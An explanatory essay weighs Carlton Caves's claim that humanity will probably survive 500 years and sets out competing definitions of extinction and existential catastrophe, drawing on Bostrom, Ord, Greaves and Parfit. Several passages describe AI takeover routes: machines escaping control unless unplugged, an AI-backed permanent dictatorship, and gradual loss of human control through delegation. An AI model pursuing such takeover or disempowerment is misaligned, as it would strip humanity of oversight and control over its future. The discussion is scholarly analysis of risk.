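# Humanity's chances of surviving the next five centuries, and how extinction differs from lesser catastrophe

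## The question and one short argument for optimism

Human extinction is the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*. Its possible causes include natural events, such as a large asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption, and things that people do or build, such as nuclear war, severe damage to the climate, engineered diseases and machines that escape control. Philosophers, physicists and statisticians have tried to estimate how likely extinction is within a given period. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they weigh the evidence differently and do not always mean the same thing by "survival" or "probability".

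In September 2016, Scientific American published *20 Big Questions about the Future of Humanity*, in which twenty scientists answered one question each. The sixth question was about the chance that *Homo sapiens* survives the next 500 years. Carlton Caves, a quantum information physicist at the University of New Mexico, called the odds good in a three-sentence answer. He counted nuclear war and ecological catastrophe as the big threats but thought neither would kill everybody. He described the fear that our electronic offspring will surpass us and decide they can do without us as the "current bugaboo", and said people could avoid that by unplugging them.

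Caves's argument has three stated premises and a fourth that he leaves unsaid:

1. A nuclear war would leave survivors.
2. An ecological disaster would leave survivors too, including one that follows from climate change.
3. If machine descendants (intelligent machines that humans build, and that come to exceed them and act on their own) threaten humanity, people can unplug them.
4. No other threat is large.

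Therefore *Homo sapiens* will probably survive the next 500 years.

Premises 1 and 2 do not depend on how likely a nuclear war or an ecological disaster is, which strengthens the argument. The risk of extinction through nuclear war is the chance that the war happens multiplied by the chance that it would kill everyone, and Caves needs only the second number to be small. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 2 chance of a large nuclear war within 500 years. If such a war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, it would add 1 in 2,000 to the risk of extinction. If it had a 1 in 10 chance, it would add 1 in 20. So a person can think nuclear war is very likely and still agree with Caves if they are confident enough that some people would survive, though Caves does not say how confident he is of this.

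In premise 3, the unplugging argument, Caves claims that people *can* avert the danger from hostile machines, not that the machines would leave survivors. His conclusion needs the stronger claim that people *will* avert it, which means noticing the threat, agreeing to act and switching the machines off in time on every occasion in five centuries when it matters.

Premise 4 depends on how complete its list of threats is, because the argument takes them one by one, and the list has only three entries. In *The end is nigh*, the philosopher John Leslie (1996) considered the same span of 500 years and covered many more threats, including biological weapons, new diseases, supernovae, self-copying nanotechnology and accidents in high-energy physics. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a Times Higher Education review of the book he published that year, lists 23 dangers from it, excluding those Leslie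 blamed on bad philosophy. "Something-we-know-not-what" appears twice. On a generous reading, Caves deals with five of the 23: nuclear war, greenhouse warming, ozone loss, pollution and computers.

A long list proves little by itself. Some of Leslie's entries are remote possibilities, such as the production of a new big bang in a laboratory, and Caves could answer others as he does nuclear war. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whose essay *Can Humans Outsmart Extinction?* ran in the same issue of the magazine, wants defences against asteroids and comets over the coming centuries, and notes that a dark comet could arrive with little warning. But he describes objects smaller than the 10-kilometre rock that killed the dinosaurs as a threat to civilisation, and some people would survive its devastation.

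Disease is the omission that should most worry a defender of Caves. Leslie recalls that when myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed 998 of every 1,000 infected rabbits. A human disease that infected all of today's roughly eight billion people and killed at that rate would still leave about 16 million alive. That seems to support Caves, but the death rate of a natural epidemic doesn't limit how deadly a designed one could be. Leslie worried about states that splice genes to make new diseases, spread them as aerosols and rely on a vaccine that then fails, a danger that none of the three stated premises addresses.

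Threats could also arrive together. According to a later article in Scientific American, humans are so hardy that they are most likely to go extinct through a combination of catastrophes. A war and a disease that would each leave survivors on their own might together leave none, if the disease strikes people whom the war has left hungry and without medicine. Premise 4 therefore has to cover combinations as well as the single threats that Caves does not mention.

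The sections on nuclear war, climate change and the recovery of survivors deal with premises 1 and 2, and the two on switching machines off deal with premise 3. The report discusses premise 4 where it covers humanity's record of survival so far and the arithmetic of five centuries.

### What counts as surviving

By Caves's definition, humanity survives if some self-sustaining population of *Homo sapiens* is alive 500 years from now, in whatever condition. A few dozen people in a shelter who are too old or too scattered to raise another generation would not count, but nearly any other group of survivors would. The Conversation's *Will humans go extinct?*, which makes an optimistic case much like Caves's, imagines the survivors of a general breakdown scavenging, returning to subsistence farming or even living as hunter-gatherers, and concedes that survival "sets a pretty low bar".

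The bar for survival is low, which is easy to forget. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who answered the next question in the same feature, describes a nuclear war between the United States and Russia that immediately kills tens to hundreds of millions of people. Caves's answer is consistent with this. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would leave some 800 million, far more than were alive at any time during nearly all of the species' history. Humanity would also survive a civilisational collapse, meaning the worldwide loss of states, industry and large-scale trade, if the people who lived through it kept having children who grew up.

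The definition is stricter about successors. If everybody changes into a new species, or machines take the place of people, then *Homo sapiens* is extinct, even if its successors thrive and regard themselves as our heirs. The astronomer Martin Rees, also in Scientific American's feature, expects that settlers on Mars will use biotechnology and cyborg techniques to adapt, and will become a new species within a few centuries. *Homo sapiens* will have survived if ordinary humans still live on Earth at that date. Leslie reports that several people in artificial intelligence thought a complete replacement by computers might be a good thing, but it would still be extinction on this definition.

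Caves uses "existential" in this narrow sense when he says that the big threats are not existential "in the sense that they would wipe us out entirely". Many philosophers follow Nick Bostrom in using the word more broadly. His definition, as given in Scientific American's *The Survival of Humanity*, also includes the permanent destruction of a substantial part of the potential of intelligent life. A philosopher who calls a permanent collapse existential and a physicist who says it is not may therefore agree about every fact. Caves was answering a question about survival, so the narrow sense is the right one for judging whether he was right.

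### Probability for something that happens at most once

The magazine asked for a chance, but it is not obvious what a chance of extinction is. The data scientist Steven Stern (2023) discusses this problem in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a response to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had given that figure for an existential catastrophe within a century. On the traditional view, probabilities are frequencies. A fair die has a 1 in 6 chance of showing a three because threes turn up in about a sixth of a long run of throws. Weather forecasts are similar. We can't repeat tomorrow many times, but we can collect all the days for which a forecaster gave a 1 in 6 chance of rain and check whether it rained on about a sixth of them. Forecasters who pass this test are well calibrated. We can't test forecasts of human extinction this way, because nobody would be left to record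 even one case.

Caves takes the Bayesian view of probabilities and does not think they are frequencies. The note about him at the end of his *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) calls them "a measure of credible belief based on what one knows", and adds that he considers this the only consistent way to think about them. The Bayesian view applies readily to single events.

Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001), in *Quantum probabilities as Bayesian probabilities*, define probability in terms of bets. Assigning probability *p* to an event means being willing to buy or sell, for *p* times *x*, a ticket that pays *x* if the event happens. Suppose someone gives humanity a probability of 0.9 of lasting 500 years and a probability of 0.3 of dying out before then. They will pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if humanity lasts, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. Exactly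 one ticket will win, so they spend $120 to get back $100. If their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1 instead, they will sell both tickets to a bookmaker for $80 and have to pay out $100. They can avoid a sure loss only if the two probabilities add up to 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and the same method yields the other ordinary rules of probability.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, says that offering a bet is the best way to test whether people believe their own probabilistic predictions. Here the bet has to be imaginary, since nobody would be alive to collect on a bet on extinction. We can imagine an oracle who already knows the outcome and will settle all bets today. The price at which a person would buy or sell a ticket on humanity's survival, as a fraction of its payout, is then the probability they assign to that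 survival.

Consistency does not determine what that price should be. A person who gives survival 0.99 and extinction 0.01 is as safe from a Dutch book as one who gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Caves and colleagues point out that, in the non-quantum case, consistency alone fixes a number only for someone who is already certain. Critics therefore complain that the Bayesian view lets people believe whatever they like. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* rejects this charge and traces the Bayesian view to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s.

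Beliefs have to change when new evidence comes in, and Bayes's theorem gives the size of the change. For example, a person might be 90 per cent sure that a nuclear war would leave survivors, which puts the odds that it would leave none at 1 to 9. New research on the climate after such a war then produces a result that is three times as likely if the war would kill everyone as if it would not. The odds become 3 to 9, and the probability that nobody would survive rises from 10 to 25 per cent. These figures are invented, but anyone who starts with the same odds and accepts the factor of three has to arrive at 25 per cent.

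Stern accepts the method but doubts there is enough evidence to use it. He argues that outcomes bearing on human extinction are scarce, so most estimates stay close to their starting points, and readers should use them to rank dangers and give little weight to the numerical values. He is right that nobody can check the calibration of such estimates, but treating them only as a ranking goes too far. Under the betting definition, probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 commit a person to very different prices for a bet, regardless of how the danger ranks against others.

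Evidence can also bear on parts of a question when it can't bear on the whole, as Stern's own example shows. Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the moon to put the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million, while Ord's figure for extinction by asteroid is 1 in a million. These estimates for one of the best documented dangers differ by a factor of 300, but that hardly affects the total risk because both are tiny. Disagreement does matter for threats that someone thinks are large. Machines are the obvious case, and Stern would put that risk much lower than Ord does.

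Forecasters can also be scored on questions that resolve in their lifetimes. In 2011, the American intelligence agencies' research arm began sponsoring a geopolitical forecasting contest. According to the CIA's *Review War and Chance*, the research arm closed the contest after two years because people who shared certain traits, including some training in numerical probability, were winning so clearly. This is decent evidence that putting numbers on beliefs is associated with better forecasts, but weak evidence about anyone's skill over five centuries.

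Caves gave no number, only the word "good". In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, took this to mean about 65 per cent. When he asked the board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, according to the account Jason Collins (2018) quotes in *How likely is “likely”?*. A later survey by David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" means but much disagreement about many other such expressions.

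"Good" is at least as vague. Leslie's book called the chance of surviving the same 500 years "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent", as quoted in Times Higher Education. A rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, which Caves has attacked in print, gives about 99.75 per cent for a species 200,000 years old. Both figures could be called good odds, but the risk of extinction is 120 times as great under the first. Caves's reasons fit a figure much nearer the second. If neither war nor ecological disaster can kill everyone, people can always unplug the machines, and no other risk is large, it is hard to see where a 30 per cent risk would come from.

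## What makes a catastrophe existential

The wider sense of "existential", which Caves does not use, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applies the term to any risk whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". On this definition, people can survive an existential catastrophe.

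Bostrom reached the definition by sorting risks on a grid. One axis is scope, which can be personal, local or global. The other is intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. In a 2013 revision, Bostrom renamed intensity "severity" and extended the scope axis to include harms that reach future generations.

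Bostrom also uses "terminal" for damage that leaves its victims alive but permanently crippled. One of his examples for an individual is a life sentence in prison, which explains the idea well because the prisoner survives but loses nearly everything he might have gone on to do. "Terminal" is still an odd word for this. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Émile Torres fairly complained that it could then mean "endurable" with some extra conditions. Torres also found that writers more often used "existential risk" as Caves does, for threats to the existence of the species.

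Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to Bostrom's grid on moral grounds. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, they point out that genocide is by definition not an existential risk, since it destroys one people and leaves the rest of humanity. Bostrom says that an endurable disaster can be very serious and quite unacceptable, but he also called even the worst wars and plagues of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". One can use his grid without accepting that remark, because it sorts harms by whether their victims could recover, not by how much we should care about them.

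Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds. In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a crunch, people live on but never become posthuman, his word for a stage with capacities far beyond ours. In a shriek, people become posthuman, but in a form that realises very little of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

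The 2013 revision defines existential risks as those that threaten intelligent life from Earth with "premature extinction" or with "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because the eventual heat death of the universe makes extinction certain, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord does not mention extinction separately because it destroys that potential anyway. Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent.

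A risk is also different from a catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because the people who ran it could not rule out disaster given what they knew. He uses probability in the same sense as Caves.

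### Global catastrophe and collapse

"Global catastrophe" is a looser term. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, who edited the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, used it for serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They did not draw an exact line, but a disaster that killed 10,000 people would fall short and one that killed 10 million would count. Many later definitions set a higher threshold, something like the death of a tenth of humanity, as Cremer and Kemp note in *Democratising Risk* (2024). That is about 800 million people today.

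Forecasters need exact definitions to agree on what they are predicting. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected predictions from subject experts and practised forecasters between June and October 2022. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. A famine that killed 800 million people evenly over thirty years would be a global catastrophe in the loose sense but would not meet the tournament's definition. Despite the tournament's name, neither threshold covers an existential catastrophe that most people survive.

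Writers also disagree about what counts as collapse. If the loss of states and industry is enough, a world of subsistence farmers has collapsed. According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord means something more extreme by unrecovered collapse, a permanent return to life without agriculture. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set no numerical threshold and ask whether societies keep, or can regain, the capacities a viable civilisation needs. They add that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that a collapse is permanent.

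### Hard cases

Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe overlap without coinciding. The last column of this table follows Bostrom and Ord.

| Outcome | Extinction | Civilisational collapse | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | No, since nobody is left | Yes |
| States and industry vanish and never return | No | Yes | Yes |
| A plague spares 4,000 people | No | Yes | Only if their descendants never recover |
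| A world tyranny lasts for good | No | No | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses and recovers after 10,000 years | No | Yes | No |
| People choose to have few children until nobody is left | Yes | Probably, on the way | Disputed |
| Machine descendants replace people and flourish | Yes | No | Disputed |

If a plague left only 4,000 of today's eight billion people alive, the tournament's organisers would call it extinction, because they set the threshold at 5,000 survivors, although *Homo sapiens* would still exist and might recover. The threshold is a reasonable proxy for extinction. Any extinction also takes the population below 5,000, so a consistent forecaster must rate the tournament's event at least as probable as extinction. The two probabilities should also be close, because few disasters would kill almost everyone and then stop at a few thousand survivors. For Bostrom and Ord, whether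 the plague was an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors' descendants manage to do.

A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people and kept the population fed and growing, because it would never end. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted only a decade as an endurable disaster, though an extremely horrible one, because humanity could eventually recover. But people living under a tyranny may not know whether it is permanent. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has made impossible to overthrow, where only the inner core knows this. Everyone else rationally keeps hoping for a liberation that will never come. She is inclined to say that the existential catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that people who later learned the truth would be discovering a catastrophe that had already happened.

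A collapse of civilisation followed by recovery after 10,000 years would be a very long dark age, and Bostrom counts dark ages as endurable if they are transitory. It would take up one per cent of a million-year future, but someone who checked on humanity after 500 years would find no sign of recovery. Recovery might also have looked hopeless when the collapse happened. Greaves discusses a way of describing such reversals, taken from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which an existential catastrophe can be followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an unlikely event that raises humanity's prospects as much as the catastrophe lowered them. Under this description, the "No" in the table is correct only if recovery was reasonably likely from the start.

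Humanity could go extinct without violence. Suppose that people everywhere freely choose small families and each generation is half the size of the one before. Nobody would die early, and no single disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, but the species would eventually die out. With 30 years between generations, eight billion people would shrink to about 77,000 in 500 years, so *Homo sapiens* would still pass Scientific American's test. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if it really were better not to exist, a collective decision to stop reproducing would not be an existential disaster, though a mistaken decision would be. His 2013 definition has no explicit exception of this kind, although someone could argue that the word "premature" implies one. Whether such a decline counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether a future without people would be a loss if nobody wanted to prevent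 it, and ethical theories differ on that.

### Machines as heirs or as the end

If flourishing machine descendants replaced humans, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but it is much less clear whether this would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definitions refer to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the machines. The online reference entry *existential risk* quotes the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, as explaining that "humanity" in this context does not mean the biological species.

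The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect. In *Mind Children* (1988), he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit our culture and carry it further than our bodies allow. He thought we should expect the machines to outlive us, as parents expect their children to. Caves also writes of "electronic offspring", but he assumes that people should stop them from dispensing with us.

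Greaves accepts part of Moravec's view, with conditions. She argues that humanity's replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors have the properties that make humans special. She takes these to be intelligence and a high degree of sentience, the capacity to have experiences that go well or badly. Even replacement by machines that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe if they created many other beings with good lives. Otherwise, nobody would be there to enjoy what the machines built.

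On the opposite view, the extinction of *Homo sapiens* is itself the loss, whatever follows. People do not value their families just as examples of intelligent life, and if a family dies in its home, better tenants moving in does not make up for the death. In a critique, CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg University, calls it strange that Bostrom's definition gives primary value to intelligent life, possibly artificial, rather than human life. Cremer and Kemp add a practical reason to study the fate of the existing species, which is that researchers can ask living people what future they want.

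Moravec's comparison of machines to children works best if the last humans live full lives and choose to have no human successors. It works badly if the machines kill eight billion people, because the machines' later happiness would do nothing for those people. An impartial observer might still judge the future as a whole to be good, so people could agree that the killing was an atrocity and still dispute whether it was existential. Sienicki and Sienicki classify human extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects, and say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to revise the classification.

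### Sudden and gradual routes

Under any of these definitions, an existential catastrophe can develop gradually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two types of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a machine far more intelligent than people. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure networks, mass surveillance and economic disruption. Each harm may be survivable, but together they weaken societies until a shock that would once have been manageable causes an irreversible collapse.

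The gradual route need not end in collapse either. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might hand over one decision after another to automated systems, each time for a good reason, until they can no longer challenge the decisions or take back the authority. Humans could remain numerous and prosperous and still lose control of their future for good. They point out that delegation alone does not cause this, since people delegate all the time and keep the means to change their minds. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why those means would disappear.

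Cremer and Kemp have a related complaint, that researchers across the field too often add up the effects of a few hazards and ask whether the total would kill everyone. They would rather ask how much a given process raises the overall likelihood of extinction in a world that already has particular weaknesses. Caves's argument is a brief example of the method they criticise, because it considers threats one by one.

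### Whose potential, and how much of it

The wider definitions all rely on "potential" or something like it, and Cremer and Kemp argue that the word implies a particular ideal of the future. They trace it to three beliefs: that there is value in becoming posthuman, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the very distant future should dominate our choices. Torres has made similar criticisms in later work. The chapter gives the example of a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's 2013 scheme, this is an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war next year would be, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. He describes that maturity in terms of the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

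Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving open what humanity's "potential" is. He proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't know whether our potential is safe until we have some idea of what it is. Ord also counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes, and calling a society dystopian requires a value judgement.

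Cremer and Kemp are right that no neutral definition is available, but this matters less for some cases than for others. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and suggest that researchers begin with dystopias that are bad under most theories of value. A brutal tyranny without end is an obvious candidate. The main disagreement is over stagnation and life without industry. Someone who thinks a billion equitable years would fulfil most of humanity's promise can use Ord's definition and not count that future as an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom's 2013 scheme would not allow.

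Greaves raises a different difficulty, which is how to define potential precisely. Suppose it is the value of the best future that remains possible. She describes a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so by this definition humanity has lost none of its potential, which can't be right. Ord has also considered defining potential as the value we should expect if humanity follows the best course open to it. But many of the worst scenarios, including permanent tyranny, are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to follow that course, and this definition assumes that it will.

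Her preferred solution is to use expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event *C* is then an existential catastrophe if

*V* − *V*<sub>*C*</sub> > α(*V* − *V*<sub>*X*</sub>)

where *V* is the expected value of the future on present evidence, *V*<sub>*C*</sub> is what it would be if *C* happened, and *V*<sub>*X*</sub> is what it would be if humanity died out at once and without pain. The fraction α marks how large a loss has to be. Greaves suggests 90 per cent, but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

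Suppose, using invented figures, that the expected value of the future is 100 before the dictatorship takes over and 0 after extinction. After the takeover, the future is worth 5 if the dictatorship lasts and 100 if people escape. With a 1% chance of escape, its expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. Humanity has lost about 94 of the original 100 units of expected value, which exceeds even the stricter threshold of 90, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe despite the small chance of escape.

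The formula does not specify what is valuable, and it uses extinction as the yardstick, so it works only for people who think extinction would be enormously bad. It also counts some temporary disasters as existential catastrophes. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom are tortured throughout their lives, after which things return to normal. The loss of value could be as great as that from extinction. Bostrom's definition excludes this case because the damage to humanity's potential is not permanent, and Greaves sees some reason to add a condition of permanence to her own definition.

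Cremer and Kemp recommend studying how likely extinction and global catastrophe are separately from the ethics of how bad they would be. Confusing the two questions has already caused errors. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance over the next century covers every kind of existential catastrophe, but the media have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction, and the title of Stern's article about it makes the same mistake.

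### What survivors settle for Caves

If Caves is right that nuclear war and ecological disaster would leave survivors who can sustain themselves, neither would directly cause extinction. Either could still be an existential catastrophe, because a permanent collapse or a permanent tyranny is existential even if people survive it. Extinction, in turn, might not be an existential catastrophe if flourishing machines replaced humanity and Moravec were right that nothing of importance had been lost, though Caves would still have been wrong about humanity's survival.

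A catastrophe can add far more to existential risk than to the risk of extinction. Suppose again that a nuclear war has a 1 in 2 chance of happening and adds 1 in 2,000 to the risk of extinction. If the war, should it happen, also has a 1 in 20 chance of leaving survivors who never rebuild, it adds a further 1 in 40 to existential risk, which is 50 times what it adds to the risk of extinction. Bostrom thought in 2002 that crunches were much less probable than bangs, but he was comparing them across all causes. Caves's view that some people would almost certainly live through a nuclear war is not a reason to dismiss its existential risk, because nearly all of that risk would then lie in what happens to the survivors.

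## Why killing everyone might be far worse than killing almost everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the moral philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he guessed that most people would believe the opposite.

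Parfit thought the difference between killing 99 per cent of people and killing everyone was greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, because extinction would also prevent humanity's future. Most people think the reverse, and going by deaths alone they seem to be right. If a war killed 99 per cent of today's eight billion people, 7.92 billion would die, and killing the survivors too would add only 80 million deaths. But Parfit noted that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, less than a second of it would have passed.

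His argument has four premises:

1. Humanity's future could be very long.
2. The lives in it would be worth living, or would achieve things of great value.
3. It is a loss if those lives never happen.
4. Extinction prevents them all, but a war that leaves survivors does not.

Others had made the point before him. Jonathan Schell's book about nuclear war, *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), treats the loss of all future generations as separate from the deaths of the living, and in a sense larger. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated the size of this loss in an article about nuclear winter, the years of cold and darkness that soot from burning cities could cause. Assuming a constant population, lifetimes of about 100 years and another ten million years for the species, he calculated that some 500 trillion people were yet to come. By that measure, the stakes were a million times greater for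 extinction than for a war that killed hundreds of millions. Some people had argued that extinction would be only about ten times as bad as such a war.

### Putting numbers on the loss

Any figure for the length of the future is an assumption. Suppose humanity would last another million years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for 80 years. That makes 125 trillion future lives. If the survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of people rebuilt at once, nearly all of those lives would still be lived. The difference between that war and one that killed everyone would then be almost 16,000 times the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. If rebuilding took 1,000 years, during which hardly anyone lived, the 99 per cent war would also prevent 125 billion future lives, but the difference between the two wars would still be about 940 times the difference between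 peace and the 99 per cent war.

Both ratios assume that the survivors eventually rebuild. Suppose they have a probability *p* of doing so, and that otherwise the future is worth nothing. The first war then destroys a fraction 1 − *p* of the expected future, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining *p*. The future is so large that the deaths themselves hardly affect this result. Parfit's ranking therefore holds only if *p* is more than about one half. At 90 per cent, the difference between the wars is nine times as great as the difference between peace and the first war. At 20 per cent, the first war destroys 80 per cent of the expected future, and the ranking reverses. Someone who doubts that survivors would recover can accept Parfit's view of the future's value and still disagree with his ranking.

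### Is it a loss never to be born?

The most common objection is that nobody suffers from not existing. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* explains that, on a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Nothing can be worse for people who never exist, so on this view the difference between Parfit's two wars is only 80 million deaths, plus whatever else the last survivors lose.

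The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), she argues that people who will never exist have no standing to reject anything, so causing extinction can be wrong only because of the pain, distress or early death of people who do exist.

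Parfit's answer starts from what he called the non-identity problem. Suppose a country uses up its natural resources. This changes who meets whom and which children they have, so the people alive two centuries later are different from those who would have lived if the country had conserved its resources. They are poorer than those others would have been, but their lives are worth living and they would not otherwise have existed, so the policy was not worse for any of them. Most of us still think it had bad effects, which means an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. In a later article on future people, Parfit adds that it can be better if the people who exist are those with better lives, even though never existing would not have been worse for them.

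This is a strong objection to the person-affecting principle as stated, but it is not enough to establish Parfit's conclusion. In these examples somebody will exist whatever we do, and we are choosing who. One could believe that any future people should be as well off as possible, but deny that there is any reason to make sure some exist.

The opposite view has awkward consequences too. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) discusses the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who, like most theorists, thinks human extinction would be the worst practically possible outcome. Roberts is seriously concerned that if extinction is bad because happy people are never born, a couple who decide against having a happy child also seem to make the world worse, which few people believe. Adding up the value of lives also leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough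 population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided all these problems, which he called Theory X, but admitted that he had not found it.

Parfit's ranking holds even if an unlived life is a much smaller loss than a death. If it counted for a hundredth as much, the difference between the two wars would still be nearly 160 times the difference between peace and the first war, assuming the million-year future and a quick recovery. A critic who rejects the ranking on this ground has to give unlived lives almost no weight.

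### Reasons that don't depend on counting lives

Parfit thought two groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness but cares about the sciences, the arts and moral progress. They would think extinction so bad because the greatest achievements in these areas lie ahead. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

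The philosopher Johann Frick gives a reason that doesn't depend on future achievements. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, which gives us reason to keep it going but not to create as many people as possible. Frick can therefore say that when the last 80 million people die, the loss of humanity is a different kind of loss from the deaths themselves. It is harder to say how bad that loss is compared with the 7.92 billion deaths in the first war. Someone could accept that humanity has value in itself and still think the first war does most of the harm.

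In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines a person who knows that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after their death. He expects that many of their activities would seem pointless to them, including long-term projects such as searching for a cancer cure. Much of what we value therefore depends on other people outliving us. This is a good reason to dread a slow extinction that people see coming. It matters less for Parfit's comparison, because a war that killed everyone quickly would leave nobody alive to feel that loss of purpose.

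The New York Review of Books criticized Ord's *The Precipice* for not fully explaining why humanity's disappearance should matter to the living. Scheffler's argument helps to answer that. Hear This Idea takes another answer from the political philosopher Edmund Burke, who saw society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Earlier generations began work they could not finish and trusted later generations to continue it. But a debt to the dead does not obviously grow with the number of people still to come, so it supports a duty to avoid extinction better than it supports the claim that killing everyone would be thousands of times worse than killing almost everyone.

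### If the future is bad

Losing a longer future is worse only if that future would have been good on balance. Hear This Idea gives reasons for optimism, including the spread of democracy and the fall in child mortality over the past century, and the prospect that technology will reduce suffering. But a century of improvement is weak evidence about the next million years, and some of the same technology could also keep a tyranny in power.

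Parfit's ranking can still hold if we are fairly pessimistic about the future. Suppose the future has a 70 per cent chance of being good and a 30 per cent chance of being equally bad. Its expected value is then 40 per cent of what it would be if a good future were certain, so extinction would still lose the equivalent of 50 trillion good lives. If the chance of a bad future is 50 per cent, the expected value is zero, and if the chance is any higher, the value is negative and counts in favour of extinction. The objection therefore works only for someone who thinks that the future is about as likely to be terrible as good, or that terrible futures would be much worse than good ones would be good.

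### If the future is short

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the length of the future in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Many people who worry about extinction think the risk is high. But if it stays high, humanity will probably not last long anyway, and an early extinction destroys less. Thorstad's simplest model gives every century of human life the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

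*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

In the example above, a century contains 12.5 billion lives, so a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century reduces the expected future from 125 trillion lives to 50 billion. That is still about six times the number of deaths in the 99 per cent war, so Parfit's ranking still holds if the survivors recover quickly. But if they need 1,000 years to rebuild and face the same risk throughout, they will probably die out first. Their expected future is then about 5.4 billion lives, and the difference between peace and the first war is nearly ten times the difference between the two wars. This may be too pessimistic, because the survivors would have fewer dangerous technologies while rebuilding.

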